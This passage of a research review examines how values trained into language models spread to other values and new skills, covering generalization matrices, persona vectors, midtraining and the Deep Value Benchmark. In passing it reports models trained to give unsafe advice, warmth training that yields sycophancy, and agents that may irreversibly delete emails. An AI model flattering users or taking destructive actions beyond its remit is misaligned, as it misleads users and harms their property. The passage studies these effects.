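Nobody has built the four models described above, but several studies cover parts of that experiment. Liu and colleagues come closest on generalization. They measured how similar pairs of values are in a model's weights, in its activations and in text, and checked which similarity best predicts how training on one value affects the other. Their study is about spread, and there is much less evidence about extension to new skills. Most of that evidence comes from researchers who tested only behaviour.

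### Training one value at a time

The values come from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Other researchers had split that document into 211 principles, which Liu and colleagues filtered and merged into 66 values. For example, a model should admit when it is withholding information, and it should leave unrelated code alone when it fixes a bug.

Liu and colleagues trained these values, one at a time, into four models that had only been pre-trained: Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 8 and 30 billion. They used two methods. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, 5,000 for each value. In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), it is trained on pairs of answers, 4,000 for each value, to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely. Public datasets contained enough pairs for only 49 of the 66 values, so the main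 comparison covers those 49 across all four models and both methods, a total of 392 training runs.

The test uses 11,188 of the value-conflict scenarios described earlier. Its score, G, is the share of the possible improvement that training achieves, so a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 gives a G of 0.5. For each combination of model and method, Liu and colleagues arrange these scores in a *generalization matrix*, with a row for each of the 49 trained values and a column for each of the 66 tested ones.

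Training on a value closed 26% to 42% of the gap in that value's own score, on average, depending on the model and method. Effects on other values were usually smaller, but a few were drastic. When Qwen-3-8B was trained with DPO, effects on other values averaged 0.18 in magnitude, but the worst was −0.79, a loss of almost four-fifths of the original score. Training on good values can also have bad side effects. For example, Liu and colleagues cite a finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that training models to be warmer makes them more sycophantic and less accurate.

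### Five ways to compare two values

Liu and colleagues computed five vectors for each value:

| Representation | How to compute it | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Convert the value's definition into a vector with a separate language model | Wording |
| Behaviour | Convert answers for and against the value into vectors in the same way, and subtract | Outputs |
| Weight | Fine-tune one copy towards the value and one away from it, and subtract their weights | Weights |
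| Persona vector | Subtract the average activations for the two kinds of answer | Features |
| Gradient | Average the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the activations in one layer | Features |

Despite its name, the gradient representation captures features, because its gradients show how the activations in one layer would have to change to lower the loss. The gradients in SEAM show how to change the weights instead. The method comes from *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, which found that predictions based on a model's internals generally correlated positively with how the model's values changed in training, but warned about possible confounders.

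For every pair of values, Liu and colleagues computed the cosine between the two vectors and measured its rank correlation with G. The best activation-based methods reached 0.45, while descriptions reached only 0.05, so how similarly two values are worded barely predicts whether training on one will affect the other. Adding examples of behaviour helped a great deal, even with the same text model, but activations still did better. Persona vectors and gradients performed best of the five methods, ahead of weights.

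No method based on a cosine could have reached a perfect score, because the cosine between two vectors is the same in both directions, while the effect of training can differ by direction. For example, training on humility might improve honesty by 0.5 while training on honesty improves humility by only 0.1. Liu and colleagues estimate that this limits any such method to a correlation of 0.89. Squaring a correlation gives roughly the share of variation it accounts for, so the best methods account for about 20% of the variation, out of a possible 79%.

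Liu's smaller pilot study, *may research note*, covered nine rules, such as not telling white lies, and had a similar result. Persona vectors predicted the spread with a correlation of about 0.32, compared with about 0.63 when the prediction was the spread measured directly in another model.

### How far this supports features over weights

The split thesis predicts this ranking, but the comparison may have been biased against weights. A weight difference contains billions of numbers, and many of them reflect chance details of a training run, such as the order of the examples. The difference also depends on how the weights are scaled, as the gradient cosine did in the query–key example. A persona vector has only a few thousand numbers, and the same rescaling leaves it unchanged. Features may therefore have predicted spread better partly because they are easier to measure.

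The matrices were more similar between different models trained with the same method (correlations of 0.87 to 0.94) than between SFT and DPO versions of the same model (0.60 to 0.69). The training method therefore predicts the matrix better than the choice of model does. "Method" here includes the data and the starting checkpoint, because the SFT and DPO runs differed in both.

Olmo and Qwen models have quite different weights, so the exact weights can't matter much to which values affect each other. Similarities between persona vectors were also consistent across models, with an average correlation of 0.84. The simplest explanation is that models with similar pre-training develop similar features for values. But different networks might also develop similar patterns of overlap among their weights, and we can't rule that out from the matrices.

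Liu and colleagues also used persona vectors from a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model to sort 266 values into four groups, including one about careful reasoning and another about supporting people emotionally. Across all the models and methods, these groups matched the measured patterns of spread better than two existing classifications did. This suggests that the information in persona vectors carries over from one model to another.

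Some of this agreement could come from the experiment's design. A single model, Qwen-3.6-27B, wrote the SFT data, labelled the DPO data, wrote the scenarios and scored the models' actions. Any associations it has between values could have made all the matrices look more alike. The results are also only correlations. For instance, if two values both favour long, cautious answers, their persona vectors may be similar and training on one may raise the other's score mainly because of that shared style. To test for causation, researchers could push two persona vectors apart during training and see whether training on one value then raises the other's score less.

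An even bigger limitation is that both vectors in each comparison represent values. The split thesis is about overlap between a value and general capability, which Liu and colleagues did not measure. They wanted values that show up in a single reply, so they also left out any principle that a judge could assess only by watching a model use tools. That removed many of the cases that would matter most for extension. In the pilot study's example, developers often train chatbots to hold back when unsure whether something is safe, but the same models may irreversibly delete emails when they work as agents. The study lists generalization across environments as a topic for later work.

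### Do similar values hold up better together?

Developers train many values at once, so Liu and colleagues also tested whether values with similar representations reinforce each other. They chose 64 sets of six values and defined a set's *coherence* as the average cosine similarity across its 15 pairs of values. They trained Qwen-3-8B on each set with 12,000 preference pairs, 2,000 per value.

To test a trained model, they inserted a reply into the conversation that violated one of the model's values, as though the model had written it. The user then asked to hear more. A robust model would return to its values instead of continuing in the direction of the inserted reply.

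Models trained on more coherent sets held to their values more often. The correlation was 0.43 when Liu and colleagues computed coherence from persona vectors, but 0.12 when they used descriptions, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 64 models. Two other ways of scoring robustness gave higher correlations for persona vectors, 0.58 and 0.62.

However, Liu and colleagues chose the 64 sets by drawing 100,000 random sets, dividing the range of coherence into four equal parts and taking 16 sets from each. This gives extreme sets much more weight than they would have in a random sample, which usually makes a correlation stronger. Coherence might help less when a developer is choosing between several ordinary sets.

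This experiment links features to how far values spread and to how well they resist an inserted reply. But an inserted reply doesn't change the weights, so the result doesn't show how many steps of fine-tuning it would take to remove the values. Researchers could find out by fine-tuning the same 64 models against their values. If the coherent sets also took longer to remove, that would be the first direct support for the deep version of the common-structure view, which holds that one structure governs both spread and resistance.

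### Different directions for the same value

The overlap between features also depends on how researchers look for them. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compares two methods. A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns to detect a value from a model's activations, and the probe directions for different values were nearly perpendicular. *Contrast directions*, which work better for steering, overlapped.

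Two values can have perpendicular probe directions even when steering a model towards one also moves it towards the other. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and that expressing value A shifts their activations by (1, 0, 1) while expressing value B shifts them by (0, 1, 1). A probe that reads only the first neuron detects A perfectly and ignores B, and one that reads only the second detects B perfectly and ignores A. These probe directions are perpendicular. But both values use the third neuron, so the shifts have a cosine of 0.5, and steering the model towards A also moves it towards B.

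Researchers using probes could therefore conclude that two values are separate, while researchers using steering find them entangled. Steering directions seem more relevant for predicting behaviour, because they show what else changes when a value changes. Persona vectors are usually steering directions. The type of direction would also affect the measured overlap between honesty and a skill, so researchers who test the split thesis should say which type they used.

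### Which layers learn the behaviour

Evidence also suggests that weights affect how far trained values spread. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports. They then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on the trained topic and on others, such as cooking and home repairs.

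A *probit* transformation replaces each percentage with the matching point on a bell curve, so 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. When training could change every layer, the two transformed rates for all five models lay close to a single line for each pair of topics. The slope measures how quickly misconduct on the other topic grows with misconduct on the trained topic.

Common training settings hardly changed the slope. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, different amounts of *weight decay*, which keeps weights small, changed it by at most 0.13. Restricting training to particular layers had a larger effect. Training only the first three layers on the medical data gave a slope of 0.63 for home repairs, while training only the last three gave 0.37. The slope was lower with the last three layers for all ten pairs of topics.

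Suppose two models initially give unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions and 16% of home repair questions. Further training raises the medical figure to 84% in both, an increase of 1 on the probit scale. The home repair figure rises to 36% if the slope is 0.63, but only to 26% if it is 0.37. So two models can behave equally badly on the trained topic but differ on other topics because training changed different weights.

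This is a problem for the claim that features alone govern generalization. When Mukherjee and colleagues changed the activations in one layer at a time, steering the middle layers produced the most unsafe advice, and the effect didn't fall steadily from early to late layers as it had with training. This makes it less convincing to reply that the difference is still one of features because training the last layers leaves the features in earlier layers untouched.

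The effect may not apply to every disposition. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models to flatter users, the flattery spread almost completely to other topics whichever layers they trained. They varied only where the model learned a behaviour, and didn't measure how much the trained weights overlapped with the weights for general capability. Their topics all involve giving advice, which the models could already do, so we can't infer from the experiment how values extend to a new skill.

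### Learning a value or its surface

A value can't extend to a new skill if the model instead learned something that merely accompanied the value in training. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by tying a value to a superficial feature and then separating the two.

In one example, a user chooses between AI tools for analysing contracts. The user always prefers a tool that avoids harm and adapts to its users over one that corrects past errors and never changes its behaviour. The model is given 5, 20 or 40 such choices, then has to predict whether the same user would choose a harmless tool that never changes or an adaptive tool that corrects its errors. If the model has learned the value, it should predict the harmless tool.

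Across nine models, predictions followed the value only 30% of the time, and every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse. Telling the models to go by the deeper value improved their scores somewhat, but they stayed below 50%.

Both rules fit the examples equally well, so the surface prediction isn't a logical error, and the result shows which rule the models prefer in that situation. The models were making predictions about another person from examples in a prompt, so their own trained values might generalize differently. Newer models might also do better than those available in 2025. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their results don't show where the models stored either rule or whether a competent model could do without it.

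Still, new skills are likely to call for values without the surface cues that usually accompany them in training. In a chatbot's training data, honesty may often appear with an apologetic tone and phrases such as "I'm not certain". A program that writes results to a log should report them honestly without any of those phrases. The earlier argument that concepts generalize better than surface cues may be right, but this benchmark suggests that models don't reliably generalize from the concept. Training examples that vary the surface cues while keeping the value constant should help.

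### Compassion that spreads and fades

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) measured how a trained value generalizes and whether it survives later training. *Midtraining* means training on extra documents between pre-training and the final stages that turn a model into an assistant. They generated a few thousand documents, such as institutional reports, that link AI assistants with compassion for animals, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on them. For comparison, they trained another copy on compassionate answers to questions about animals.

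They tested the models on ANIMA, a set of 26 questions about situations that affect animals. These are the scores before and after further training on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals:

| Later training examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The advantage of training on documents had disappeared after 5,000 examples. The model trained on documents lost about 25 points overall, but the other model gained about 11, although its later training had nothing to do with animals. Part of the score must therefore measure something other than compassion, such as skill at answering questions. In a separate experiment, ordinary instruction training raised the base model's score from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%.

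The large gap at the start doesn't prove that documents are a better format either. The model trained on documents learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion, while the one trained on answers learned from only 0.19 million, because its training ignored the text of the questions.

Compassion for animals also spread to humans, whom the documents never mentioned. Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared the model trained on animal welfare documents with one trained on documents about urban density. The animal welfare model scored significantly higher on a set of 15 questions, mostly about compassion for people, and the difference remained after ordinary instruction training.

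The lasting spread to humans and the vanishing advantage on ANIMA can both hold because they come from different comparisons. The first compares compassion training with unrelated training, and the second compares two kinds of compassion training. One kind can lose its lead over the other and still leave compassion stronger than it would have been without either.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh believe the documents strengthened a general representation of compassion. That would be a feature-level explanation, but their main experiments measured answers, not activations or weights. Computing persona vectors for compassion towards animals and towards humans, before and after midtraining, could show whether the two had moved closer together.

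They also point out that Tice and colleagues got a different result, in which the effects of documents about well-behaved AI systems survived later fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues trained base models on the documents, whereas Brazilek and Tidmarsh often used a model that had already learned to follow instructions. The order of training may explain the difference, but neither study was designed to isolate its effect.

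### Surviving a new skill is not the same as governing it

Later training also affects whether a value survives. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to have compassion for animals during midtraining, then trained it further on either coding or helpfulness. The compassion survived the coding training but weakened considerably after the helpfulness training. According to the paper, this is because helpfulness competes with compassion for the same space in the model's representations, while coding does not.

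If that is right, feature-level entanglement made compassion easier to lose. This is in some tension with the idea that overlap with capability helps a value extend. A value that shares few features with coding may survive training on code because it doesn't affect how the model writes programs.

A small calculation shows how overlap can both help and hurt. Let x be a vector of length 1 representing the features that a situation activates, and let w·x be the model's tendency to act on a value in that situation. After value training, w equals v, the vector for a familiar situation, so the tendency there is 1. Let t be the vector for a situation that involves a new skill, and let c be its cosine with v. Before any training on the skill, the model's tendency to act on the value in the new situation is c.

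Now suppose that training on the skill teaches the model to ignore the value in that work, so that w·t falls to zero. Gradient descent changes w to v − ct, and the tendency in the familiar situation becomes 1 − c². Training could also reward the value until w·t reaches 1, which makes the familiar tendency 1 + c(1 − c). With low and high overlap, the results are:

| | c = 0.1 | c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
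| New work, before skill training | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Familiar situation, after training that ignores the value | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Familiar situation, after training that rewards the value | 1.09 | 1.24 |

After training that ignored the value, a model with low overlap would still act on it almost as before in familiar situations, even though it no longer did so in the new work. A model with high overlap would show a clear loss in familiar situations. Researchers who tested only those situations might therefore prefer the low-overlap model, even though its value never had much influence on the skill. Overlap makes the model more likely to act on the value when it starts new work, but it also makes the value easier to change through whatever the new training rewards.

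In this example, the skill's training data affects the outcome more than the amount of overlap does. This may partly explain why studies of midtraining disagree. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes one study in which training on documents about a constitution improved a model's behaviour in agentic tests it wasn't trained on. The improvement could also persist through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. This result is close to real extension. In another study, the effects tended to disappear after reasoning training, and realistic chat and agentic tests showed no clear benefit.

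Other results in the same review are also mixed. Chloe Li and colleagues developed *model spec midtraining*, in which a model reads documents about its intended values before training on examples of good behaviour. This can change how the model generalizes from those examples. But in another study, constitutional midtraining had weaker effects when models had to resist active pressure. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* therefore focuses on how midtraining interacts with later training.

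These findings show that trained values sometimes extend to agentic work and sometimes don't. To connect this difference with a level of entanglement, researchers would have to measure overlap before the skill training begins, use it to predict which values will extend, and vary what the skill training rewards. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) lists as open the more basic question of whether the alignment properties it studied would survive later reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. Its experiments used only supervised fine-tuning.
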